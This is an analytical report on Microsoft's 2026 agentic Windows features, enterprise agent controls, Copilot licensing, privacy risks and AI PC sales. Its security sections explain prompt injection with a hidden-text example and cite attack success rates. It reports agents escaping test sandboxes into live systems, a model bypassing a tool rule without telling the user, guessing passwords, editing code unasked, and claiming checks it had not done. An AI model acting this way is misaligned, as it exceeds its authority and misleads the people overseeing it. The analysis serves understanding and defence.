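Intune has a separate software compliance policy for unwanted agents, including those that don't support MXC. The administrator enters the identifier of a forbidden app, and Intune marks any PC with that app installed as noncompliant. If the company's Conditional Access rules require compliant devices, the whole PC loses access to protected company data, even while the agent is inactive. The employee can uninstall the app and request a new check to get access back.

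Separate identities are supposed to make this kind of block unnecessary, since it shuts out the employee along with the agent. But Burgerhout welcomed it because companies already use the same mechanism to exclude PCs with outdated versions of Windows or no encryption.

The compliance policy also has a large gap, because administrators cannot select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, the JavaScript package manager. Many coding agents come in these forms. For instance, a programmer could install Codex CLI through npm, and the policy would have no app to match. Defender's discovery of local agents may still find it, but the policy could not act on it directly.

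### What was available in early December

| Tool | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Agent 365 | On sale since May 2026; many newer features in preview |
| Intune containment policy for MXC | Private preview on November 20 |
| Intune software compliance policy | Public preview on December 5 |
| Defender discovery of local agents | Generally available |
| Defender runtime protection for local agents | Generally available |
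| Agent 365's combined view of each agent's risk | Preview |
| Entra Agent IDs on connected cloud platforms | Rolling out, due to finish in December |
| Entra separation of agents and users on PCs | Promised "soon" in October; general release not confirmed |

According to Nair, the containment policies that Microsoft (2026) described as "rolling out" were still in private preview on November 20, so only selected customers could use them. The compliance policy was open to more companies and was still in public preview on December 5, according to KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* (2026).

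A company could therefore get more protection in December from Defender than from the new identity and containment controls, which Microsoft had emphasized in October.

### What the licenses cost

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month as an add-on, a price Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) reproduced from Microsoft's answers in August. One licensed user can manage any number of agents, within ordinary service limits. The customer must already have a qualifying subscription, and Microsoft's list of these includes Microsoft 365 E5 for large companies and Business Premium for smaller firms.

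Microsoft also sells a larger package, E7, for $99. It combines E5 ($60), the workplace version of Copilot ($30), Agent 365 ($15) and extra Entra features ($12), which would cost $117 if bought separately, according to SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026). The annual costs below are for 200 employees.

| Licenses | Per user per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | $60 | $144,000 |
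| E5 and Agent 365 | $75 | $180,000 |
| E5, Agent 365 and Copilot | $105 | $252,000 |
| E7 | $99 | $237,600 |

E7 is cheaper for a company that wants both Copilot and Agent 365 for every employee. A company that only wants to manage agents would pay $57,600 a year more for E7 than for E5 and Agent 365. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, called E7 "a significant tax" on top of E5 and doubted its appeal because demand for Copilot had been limited. SAMexpert warned that the price per employee excludes usage charges for building and running agents.

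### What small firms and home users have instead

A ten-person firm with Business Premium could add Agent 365 for $1,800 a year. That may not cover everything described above, because Defender's local agent discovery and runtime protection require Defender for Endpoint Plan 2. The firm should check its Defender edition before buying Agent 365.

Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) found that certain Microsoft 365 subscriptions now include basic figures on agents at no extra cost, such as how many people use them and how often they fail. But these figures cover only Microsoft's own agents and those built on its platforms, so they would not show that an employee had installed Claude Code.

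Firms without Intune can still keep a list of permitted agents, turn on each agent's sandbox by hand and create separate, limited accounts for agents in online services. This is manageable with five PCs, but an employee with administrator rights can undo the settings on a PC, and the firm won't find out unless someone checks.

Home users get any containers that an agent's developer has built in, as well as Defender's protection against prompt injection, which Microsoft provides to all Windows customers. Windows can give an isolation session a local ID, so they do not need Entra to separate an agent from themselves. If an agent doesn't support these sessions, its owner can run it in a second, non-administrator Windows account and share only the folders it needs. This is less convenient than a built-in control, but it keeps the agent out of the owner's private files and doesn't require a subscription.

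## Privacy and security risks of agents on a PC

A Copilot that gathers documents for a tax return could harm its user in four ways. It could send a medical letter to a cloud service along with the bank statements. Hidden text in a downloaded PDF could redirect the agent. It could delete last year's return while tidying a folder. It could also try to sign in to the user's bank to fetch a missing statement, even though the user had only asked it to search the laptop.

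Many Windows users judge Microsoft's promises about these risks by an earlier feature, Recall.

### Recall, from 2024 to 2025

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a main feature of the first Copilot+ PCs. It saved a screenshot every few seconds, and a local model extracted the text so that users could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft stressed that the screenshots stayed on the PC.

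The security researcher Kevin Beaumont soon showed that Recall kept the extracted text in a database with no encryption of its own. Windows encrypted the whole drive, but that mainly protects data on a laptop stolen while it is off. Once the user had signed in, malware running under the same account could copy a searchable record of private messages and bank details. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked Microsoft what safeguards it had.

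Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch in June 2024, days before the PCs went on sale. It redesigned Recall to stay off unless the user turned it on. It also encrypted the database, required a face, fingerprint or PIN to open it, and moved the processing into a protected area of memory that other programs cannot read. Microsoft added a filter to screen out passwords and card numbers. Windows Insiders received this version in November 2024, and wider release began in April 2025.

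The redesign fixed the worst problem, but the filter was unreliable. Tom's Hardware found in December 2024 that Recall still saved some card numbers. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its window.

### Microsoft's warnings in late 2025

Microsoft was more open about the risks when it began testing agents in Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) warned that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". It also warned that malicious text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and cause it to leak data or install malware.

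The warning attracted more attention in November, when Insiders began receiving the features. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted a support page's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". By December, Microsoft had softened this to a recommendation that users read about and understand the implications.

Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes three protections: the setting was off by default, only an administrator could turn it on, and each agent worked in its own account. But once the setting was on, it applied to everyone who used the PC. Agents could then get permission to read and change files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos, where many people keep nearly all their personal files.

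At first, users could restrict access to those folders only by turning the whole setting off. A later test version let them choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice applied to all six folders at once. "Allow always" is hard to reconcile with a principle on the same page, that users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken".

Privacy Guides' *Windows Announces “Experimental Agentic Features,” Admits Potential for Prompt Injection and Malware* (2025) compared the features with Recall. The privacy group credited Microsoft with trying to isolate agents but argued that a PC would always be less secure with the features than without them. The same is true of email and web browsers, which most people consider worth the risk. Microsoft still has to show that an agent is useful enough to justify its access.

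Customers were also hostile. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) discussed the backlash with Davuluri, who had called Windows an "agentic OS" in a post that November. The October 2026 plan revived the argument. *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot*, a French report, described system administrators who were angry about giving Copilot access to the file system. No regulator appears to have announced an inquiry into the October features, whose release was still unconfirmed in early December.

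### Private files and the promise of local processing

Concern about sending data to the cloud was one of the main reasons for Copilot+ PCs, according to Briefly's *The first building blocks of an agentic Windows OS*. In October, Microsoft responded by asking for permission and doing more of the work on the PC.

Local processing protects private files from the risks of sending them to a cloud company, but many other threats don't involve a cloud model. If a company never receives a file, it cannot store it, show it to an employee, expose it in a data breach or hand it to a court. A law firm whose clients forbid uploads might be able to use an assistant only if it runs locally.

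| Threat | Does running the model on the PC help? |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider keeps or leaks the file | Yes, unless the task moves to the cloud |
| A thief steals a laptop that is switched off | No; drive encryption provides the protection |
| Malware runs in the user's account | No; a stored index may help it find valuable files |
| A relative or colleague knows the user's PIN | No |
| The agent sends the file to the wrong person | No; a local model can use online tools too |

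The exception in the first row matters because hybrid intelligence is designed to move work between the PC and the cloud. As GitHub Copilot's router shows, a cloud model that takes over a task needs some of the text the local model already read. A user who agrees to a local search of the Documents folder may not realize that Copilot could send a letter from it to a data center to answer a difficult question about that letter. Copilot would have to ask again before sending the letter to stay within what the user thought they had allowed.

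Microsoft should also protect the semantic search index as carefully as the documents themselves. The index stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each passage, and software can often turn these vectors back into words. John Morris and colleagues showed this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), using a method that exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages. An attacker needs access to the model that made the vectors, which is likely if that model is on the same PC. Deleting a document should also delete its entry in the index.

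The original version of Recall processed data locally, but it collected so much private information in one poorly protected place that a thief would have needed only one file.

### How prompt injection works

Suppose a user asks Copilot to summarize a banana bread recipe saved from the web. Someone has added a request at the bottom of the page, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to end their summaries with a joke about penguins. Copilot summarizes the recipe well, then adds a penguin joke. The joke is harmless, but a stranger has controlled part of what Copilot did.

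The trick works because the model receives the user's request and the recipe page as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where the request ends and the page begins, but the model is only trained to follow them, which does not guarantee that it will treat the page purely as information. Ordinary software can separate commands from data more strictly, so a calculator never treats a number as a command.

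Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over anything in a file, and this usually works. They can't train a model to ignore every instruction in a file, because a user may ask it to follow the steps in a manual. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that makes it misjudge. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

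The damage from an attack depends on what the agent can read and do. An attacker could steal data through an agent that reads private files, opens documents from strangers and can send messages, but could do little harm through one that only summarizes recipes. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs a company $5.89 million. That estimate is a poor guide to the harm to a household, which might lose a password or a set of family photographs.

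Researchers have already found such flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of the assistant. One from 2025, called EchoLeak, could have leaked a company's data without the victim clicking on anything. In June, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) described another that exposed files, emails and account sign-in codes. A similar flaw in an assistant that can also read local files could expose more data.

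### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 outside attackers made about 272,000 attempts to trick 13 models in 41 invented situations. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer.

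In one situation, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing message caused the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looked normal, so the user had no reason to check the inbox.

Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the more capable models, and capability was only weakly linked to resistance across the 13 models.

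These rates are higher than a real attacker could expect from a single attempt. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess what an agent was doing. But an attacker can send the same document to many people, and an attack that worked on 0.5% of 10,000 recipients would succeed 50 times.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

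1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some defenses stop every version of an attack, but repetition clearly helps the attacker.

The competition used models that were at least a generation old by December 2026. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for newer models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in Anthropic's tests, using the results with extended reasoning where the company reported them separately.

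| Model | Task | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Using a browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Using a browser | 31.5% | – |
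| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Using a browser | 3.7% | 0% |

The Opus 4.5 results come from Anthropic's account of its browser defenses, the Opus 4.6 results from VentureBeat's reporting, and the last two rows from Anthropic's tests of Opus 5. The tests differed, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. But it does show that the same model can resist every attack on a coding task and still fail often when it operates a screen. The screen results are more relevant to Copilot Actions, which worked partly through the screen.

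Opus 5's attack success rate of zero depends on two extra layers of software. One looks for hidden instructions before the model reads the data, and the other blocks dangerous actions. A product that uses Opus 5 without these layers would not get the same protection. The test also had only 129 scenarios, so even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts.

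Later models still do not resist every injection attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported resistance similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content, Cross reported, so about one in 35 succeeded. In November, the security company PromptArmor claimed in *FrontierBreach* successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from alarming results, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

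Companies are hard to compare because they publish different information. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored close to the maximum on common tests, so it trained another AI model to find new weaknesses.

Copilot runs mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so these results are relevant to it. They are less relevant to the local models, which are smaller and compressed. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on an open Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They selected those attacks for release, so the number does not prove that open models are more vulnerable in general. It is still a reason for Microsoft to test the exact local versions it gives customers and publish the results.

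Microsoft plans to use Defender to detect prompt injection attacks and MXC to limit the damage. A container without network access would stop a hijacked program from uploading a tax return. But Copilot will sometimes need both private files and a network connection, and in those cases the container can only limit where data can be sent.

### Mistakes with no attacker

An agent can also do damage by misunderstanding a request or getting a detail wrong. In December 2025, The Register reported that a developer had asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a project's temporary files. By the developer's account, the agent ran the delete command on the whole drive instead of the project folder, and the files did not go to the Recycle Bin.

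This one person's report shows how quickly such mistakes can become serious on a PC, but not how often they happen. When a chatbot writes the wrong file path, the user has a chance to notice it, whereas an agent that can run commands may delete the files before anyone has read the path.

In the tax example, a mistake that is harder to notice could do just as much harm. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's behavior in training, it found cases where the model invented the contents of files or claimed to have done checks it had not done. An assistant that behaved this way might report that it had checked all twelve bank statements after opening only nine. The user would have to count the files to find the mistake, which is part of the work Copilot was supposed to do for them.

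Microsoft responds to these risks mainly by limiting the folders an agent can access, keeping a record of its completed work and allowing it to be stopped. In its guide to local agents, Microsoft also tells developers that they can keep human confirmation for sensitive actions, which leaves the decision to whoever builds the agent.

A stricter default would prevent many of these accidents. To gather tax documents, Copilot needs to read the originals and write copies to one new folder, but it does not need to change or delete the originals. The 2025 preview nevertheless granted both read and write access to all six folders. Users who let an agent change files should keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. A synchronized cloud folder may not be enough, because deleting a file on the PC usually deletes the cloud copy too, although many services let users restore it for a limited time.

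### Agents that exceed their instructions

Some agents go beyond their instructions even when they appear to understand them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during cybersecurity testing. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

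These incidents are weak evidence of how often a PC assistant would misbehave, because the tests were designed to measure hacking skill. A request to find wage statements gives an agent no comparable reason to break into anything. But the incidents show that a capable agent can escape an environment that its developers believed was closed. Microsoft's default container shares its kernel with the rest of Windows, so a serious kernel flaw could also let an agent escape.

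While monitoring Opus 5, Anthropic found examples closer to office work. In one, the system's instructions forbade the model to open websites with command-line tools. When its approved web tool could not load a page, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning, argued that it did not apply, and used a command-line tool without telling the user. In another, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

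Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If an agent needs 50 responses to finish a task and the risk in each is independent, the chance of such an attempt is less than 0.5% per task. That is low for one person, but a million such tasks could include several thousand attempts.

Smaller oversteps were much more common. In training, Opus 5 frequently added fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested. In one coding session, a user asked only for an explanation of a program. The model noticed a bug, considered asking permission to fix it, and then changed the code without asking. It reported the change and offered to undo it. Many programmers would forgive this, but an assistant that changed a figure in a tax document without asking would be much less welcome.

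The risk depends heavily on the choice of model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan tests designed to elicit improper shortcuts from agents. GPT-6.2 Astra took such shortcuts in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one test, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

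Microsoft again responds by enforcing limits outside the agent. This works for forbidden folders and websites, but less well for instructions such as "explain this but don't change it", unless someone turns them into permissions before the task begins. If Copilot still has write access from an earlier task, Windows will allow edits the user did not request.

### Do people read permission prompts?

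Microsoft relies on the user's permission for all four risks. But people who see many prompts often approve them without reading.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues tested whether phone users notice and understand app permissions. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before users installed it. In both a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

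A Copilot permission prompt would have the same problem, because it would interrupt users who want to get on with something else. It could also be harder to judge. A phone user can ask why a flashlight app needs their contacts, but a request to open the "Bank" folder looks sensible while Copilot is working on the user's taxes, even if hidden text in a PDF triggered it.

A warning's design can change how people respond to it. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users continued past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate in Chrome, but only 33% in Firefox. They continued past fewer of the warnings about malware and fraudulent sites, about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. Design may not explain the whole gap between the browsers, because they had different users and showed warnings in different situations.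 Still, the study is good evidence that people do not ignore every warning.

Copilot would do better with a few specific permission prompts than with many vague ones. A single request to "read Documents and copy 14 files to Tax 2026" is easier to judge than fourteen requests to open a file. Once the user approves it, Copilot could interrupt them only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting an original, sending a file to another person or moving a private document to the cloud. "Allow always" removes even those interruptions, so it makes sense only for an agent whose access is already narrow.

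## How many people have AI PCs, and what they use them for

Copilot's new abilities are for Copilot+ PCs, so their reach depends on how many people use these PCs. Microsoft's October figures cover the number of Copilot+ PCs that manufacturers build and how much AI work runs on them, but not how many people use them or for what.

### The Copilot+ standard and its first features

Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs on May 20, 2024, and the first ones went on sale that June. Microsoft's *Accelerating innovation* (2024), a post for business customers, promoted "hybrid AI" more than two years before the San Francisco event.

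Good laptops already had the memory and storage that the standard requires, but their NPUs fell far short of 40 trillion operations per second. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot PCs* (2024), a transcript of the launch, gives a maximum of 10 trillion for the previous generation, so someone who had bought an "AI PC" a few months earlier usually had a machine that didn't qualify. At first only Qualcomm's chips were fast enough, but AMD and Intel released chips that met the standard later in 2024.

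Even without Recall, the first buyers got captions that translated speech into English, an image generator in Paint and extra effects for video calls. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* found the AI features unconvincing but credited Microsoft with reshaping premium PCs.

### Sales in the first year

Market researchers mostly count "AI-capable" PCs, a much broader group than Copilot+ PCs. Canalys, a research firm now part of Omdia, includes any desktop or laptop with dedicated AI hardware. That covers Windows PCs whose NPUs are too slow for the Copilot+ standard, as well as recent Macs.

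| Period | AI-capable PCs shipped | Share of all PCs | How many were Windows or Copilot+ PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 8.8 million | – | Macs made up 59% |
| July–September 2024 | 13.3 million | 20% | Windows PCs made up 53% |
| October–December 2024 | 15.4 million | 23% | – |
| April–June 2025, European distributors only | 1.2 million | – | Copilot+ PCs made up 9% |

The first three rows are Canalys figures, and the last is from the research firm Context, reported in TechRadar's *AI PCs are here*. Nine percent of 1.2 million is only 108,000 Copilot+ PCs, a year after launch. Marie-Christine Pygott, an analyst at Context, blamed this on high prices and a lack of uses.

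Microsoft expected 50 million Copilot+ PCs to be sold in the first year, according to a May 2024 news report that techyes reposted. In the first full quarter, about 7 million Windows PCs shipped with an NPU of any speed, or 12% of all Windows PCs shipped, Digit.fyi reported. Many of them did not meet the Copilot+ standard, and even counting them all, a year's sales at that rate would have been 28 million. Sales were growing, but they would have had to grow very quickly to reach 50 million.

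### What "over 40 percent" counts

In October 2026, Davuluri said that Copilot+ PCs made up more than 40% of the laptops being built for business, or tens of millions of PCs a year, according to Millward.

This is a share of business laptops, so it leaves out desktops and the laptops that people buy for themselves. It is also a share of laptops produced, some of which may still be in warehouses. Even the usual sales statistics don't show whether anyone is using a PC. IDC (2025), for example, counts a PC as shipped when it reaches a distributor or a customer. A company may then keep the laptop in a stockroom for months, or turn off its AI features before giving it to an employee.

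The figure is plausible as a count of production. Bouchard and Ngatia (2026), in *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence*, put worldwide shipments at 65.6 million PCs in the first quarter of 2026, so 250 million is a reasonable round number for a year. If three-quarters of those are laptops and half of the laptops are for business, then 40% is

250 million × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 37.5 million

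Context's 9% and Davuluri's higher percentage aren't directly comparable, because Context counted Copilot+ PCs among AI-capable PCs at European distributors, while Davuluri counted them among business laptops. Much of the real growth probably came from the chipmakers. Counterpoint Research's *AI Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026* expected a growing share of new laptops to meet the Copilot+ requirements because their processors came with a fast enough NPU. A company that orders its usual business laptop may now get a Copilot+ PC without asking for one.

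In September 2026, two weeks before the event, Microsoft and Qualcomm confirmed that they no longer described new devices as Copilot+ PCs, according to TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026). Morales (2026) noted in *Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years* that the new Surface devices still met the hardware requirements. Davuluri still used the label for his statistics in October, and he may have been counting PCs that meet the standard but don't carry the name.

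Some new PCs do not meet the requirement. Microsoft began selling Surface models with 8 GB of memory in 2026. IDC expected the memory shortage to raise average PC prices by 18.3% that year. On November 3, Davuluri published a post about making Windows 11 work better on 8 GB machines. Owners of those PCs would not get the Copilot features he had promoted four weeks earlier.

### How many PCs can run the coding model

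MAI-Code-1.1-Flash has a far smaller potential audience because Microsoft recommends more than 120 GB of memory to run it. *Microsoft plays the Windows card in the AI game* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the RTX Spark computers designed for the model began shipping on October 16, so they had been on sale for only seven weeks by early December.

Microsoft's *Computex 2026* (2026) refers to a billion Windows users. Suppose manufacturers had sold 500,000 RTX Spark computers and one buyer in five had paid for 128 GB. Both numbers are guesses, and generous ones for such expensive machines. The share of Windows users with a suitable new PC would be

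500,000 × 0.2 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.01%

That is one Windows user in 10,000. Some people already owned AMD machines with 128 GB, or workstations with several graphics cards, that could run the model with some effort. Even if those brought the total to a million, the share would be 0.1%. It would be higher among programmers, who are a minority of Windows users.

Copilot's promised features could reach many more people. If 50 to 100 million Copilot+ PCs are in use, which fits production of tens of millions a year, roughly 5% to 10% of Windows users have one. On that estimate, at least nine in ten users had PCs that could not run the features that got most of the attention in October.

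### Two trillion inferences a month

Davuluri also said that PCs were running more than 2 trillion inferences a month locally, for search, images, video calls and other purposes. An inference is one run of a model on one input, such as a video frame, a passage of text or a photograph. For a language model, one inference could mean generating a whole answer or a single token, depending on the counting method.

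Two trillion inferences over 30 days is about 67 billion a day. The next table divides that daily total among three possible numbers of PCs. Its last column gives the length of 30-frame-per-second video that would use up one PC's daily share if a model processed each frame once.

| Assumed PCs in use | Inferences per PC per day | Equivalent length of video |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 2,667 | 89 seconds |
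| 50 million | 1,333 | 44 seconds |
| 100 million | 667 | 22 seconds |

To blur the background of a video call, a model has to find the outline of the person again and again as they move. If it does this for every frame, a half-hour call takes

30 frames × 60 seconds × 30 minutes = 54,000 inferences

About 37 million such calls would account for all 2 trillion. With 50 million PCs in use, that is less than one half-hour call per PC per month. Most office workers have many more calls than that, so either few of them use the NPU for video effects or Microsoft counts differently. Microsoft might, for instance, process only some frames or count a whole call as a single use. Some meeting apps also do their own blurring without the NPU.

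Video effects are a prominent use of AI PCs in Microsoft's marketing. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs* gives automatic framing, which keeps a moving speaker in the picture, as an example of what NPUs do, and a Microsoft page about business laptops lists captions and audio improvements during calls. Some of these features don't require a Copilot+ PC, because the slower NPUs of 2023 could run Windows Studio Effects, Microsoft's set of video call effects.

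Semantic search can add many inferences to Davuluri's figure even if a PC's owner never opens Copilot. The indexing program runs a model on each passage and picture, so a new PC with 20,000 of them would make at least 20,000 inferences before its owner searched for anything.

In September 2025, Microsoft's Steven Bathiche said that Copilot+ PCs averaged 1.4 trillion "inference steps" a month, according to tbreak's *The PC is dead. Long live the PC*. If the 2026 figure counts the same thing, local AI work grew by about 43% in a year. But manufacturers were adding tens of millions of Copilot+ PCs over the same period, so the number in use probably grew faster. The average Copilot+ PC may therefore have done less AI work in 2026 than in 2025, which could happen if people with little interest in AI received these PCs as ordinary replacements.

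The number of people who choose to use a local AI feature each week would be a much better measure of demand. A monthly count for each feature would also distinguish an image someone asked for from the thousands of video frames in a meeting.

### Did buyers want AI?

The evidence suggests that people mostly bought AI PCs in place of other PCs. If AI had persuaded people to buy computers they would not otherwise have bought, total sales should have risen as AI PCs spread. Between July and September 2024, the first full quarter for Copilot+ PCs, shipments of AI-capable PCs rose 49% from the previous quarter. But shipments of all PCs fell 2.4% from a year earlier, to 68.8 million, IDC (2024) reported, and much of the demand was for cheap models. One quarter is weak evidence, and IDC attributed the fall partly to unusually strong sales in the quarter before.

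Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote in March that neither AI features nor Copilot+ PCs had increased sales of new Windows PCs, citing data from the 2025 holiday season. Dell, one of the largest PC makers, admitted in January 2026 that AI alone was not enough to sell a computer, according to TechSpot. Dell's statement is somewhat more credible because the company would gain from claiming the opposite.

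Many customers had a more pressing reason to buy, because Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. PCs that still used it then stopped receiving routine free security updates. Many older machines do not meet the requirements of Windows 11, so their owners had to pay for extended updates, accept the risk or buy a new PC. Counterpoint Research expected companies to keep replacing PCs for this reason well into 2026. Bouchard and Ngatia attributed the growth in early 2026 mainly to this migration, new products and customers who bought early because they expected prices to rise.

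All of this comes from sales figures, analysts and one manufacturer. Without a good survey of recent buyers, it is hard to rule out that a minority wanted AI, or that some companies bought faster NPUs to be ready for later software. Such a survey would ask buyers why they replaced their PC, before mentioning AI, and then which AI features they had used in the past week.

Microsoft can still benefit from replacement purchases. A company that bought Copilot+ PCs only because Windows 10 was expiring will already have suitable hardware if the new Copilot proves useful. Companies will not buy many 128 GB computers this way, because few replace an ordinary office laptop with one that costs nearly $6,000.

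### The "agentic OS" backlash

In November 2025, while promoting a conference session shortly before that year's Ignite, Davuluri wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS". The phrase meant that Windows would carry out tasks for its users as well as run their programs. ITPro's *Microsoft's Windows chief wants to turn the operating system into an agentic* reported replies such as "no one wants this".

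Many critics were less concerned with agents than with the state of Windows. They complained about slow performance, an inconsistent interface and default settings that annoyed developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Windows boss posts lackluster response to ‘agentic OS’ backlash*. They asked why Microsoft wasn't fixing those problems first. Gergely Orosz, who writes a popular newsletter for software engineers, saw no reason for developers to choose Windows.

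The Stack's *We have work to do admits Windows president after agentic fury* reported that Davuluri replied to Orosz, "we know we have work to do on the experience", and named inconsistent dialog boxes and the needs of expert users among the problems. Windows Central's *Windows president addresses current state of Windows 11 after AI backlash* reported that he also wrote that direct comments did not always match the data from Microsoft's own feedback systems. He had a point, since people who reply to an executive on X are not a representative sample of a billion users. But developers were overrepresented among the critics, and Microsoft needs developers to build agents for Windows.

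In March 2026, Davuluri promised to improve the quality of Windows. Microsoft would remove unnecessary Copilot features from Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool, and force fewer updates on users. Directions on Microsoft suggested that the company was responding to the disappointing holiday sales and to a faulty update that broke many PCs and that Microsoft had to withdraw twice.

Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), Davuluri's progress report of July 31, lists many changes, such as letting users move the taskbar, pause updates for longer and skip them while setting up a new PC. Davuluri wrote that File Explorer, the Start menu and sign-in had become faster or more reliable, but he gave no measurements. Many of the changes had reached only Windows Insiders, so most customers would have seen little improvement in the first four months. Microsoft planned to start releasing these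 changes more widely in the fall.

Davuluri still backed agents in his September interview with Foley, where he presented them alongside his commitment to reliability. The two aims can be compatible, because a person might welcome an assistant that finds lost files and still dislike a Copilot button in Notepad. But they compete for engineers' time and customers' patience.

### How reviewers received the October event

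Nadella seemed aware of the problem before he went on stage. In September he said of the AI industry, "I think we are way too self-obsessed", and added that ordinary people want to see its benefits. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, doubted that Nadella's executives were listening and wrote that average PC users wondered why their operating system needed a chatbot.

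After the event, Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft buried its best Windows 11 and Surface features*, praised the new Windows Search and the Surface Laptop Ultra but found the presentation confusing and full of AI jargon. Microsoft's main post that day, reproduced in *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, supports the complaint. In it, Microsoft promises that new "primitives" will let organizations "secure, observe, and govern agents with confidence". Few people choosing a laptop would know this programmer's word for basic building blocks. The post puts Windows Search, which needs no special hardware, last among its five main points.

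Hall (2026), in *Windows is getting its most significant upgrade in half a decade*, was more impressed by the scale of the changes, but introduced them with a weary joke: "Thought you'd escape from AI today? Sorry, you won't". Both reviewers were reacting to a presentation. Neither Hall nor people who already owned a Copilot+ PC could try the Copilot features yet.

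## How the plan compares with Apple's

For programmers who want to run AI models on their own computers, the main alternative to a Windows PC is a Mac. In 2020, Apple introduced the M1, its first Mac chip with unified memory, in laptops that started at about $1,000. A year later, Apple (2021) brought faster unified memory to its professional laptops with the M1 Pro and M1 Max. Apple promoted these laptops mainly to video editors and other creative professionals, but their large, fast memory also suits language models. The M1 Max's memory delivered 400 GB per second, a third more than the N1X's memory delivers five years later.

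Microsoft invited the comparison. It published speed tests against Apple's M5 Pro chip and offered cash to people who traded in a MacBook Pro.

### Microsoft's speed claims

Millward reported that, at the October event, Microsoft claimed RTX Spark PCs produced the first token about twice as fast as Apple's M5 Pro, generated images four times as fast and generated video six times as fast. On its trade-in page, Microsoft claimed a slightly smaller advantage for video and added a claim about 3D graphics.

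| Claim against the M5 Pro | Test details on the trade-in page |
|---|---|
| About 2 times as fast to the first token | None |
| About 4 times as fast at generating images | None |
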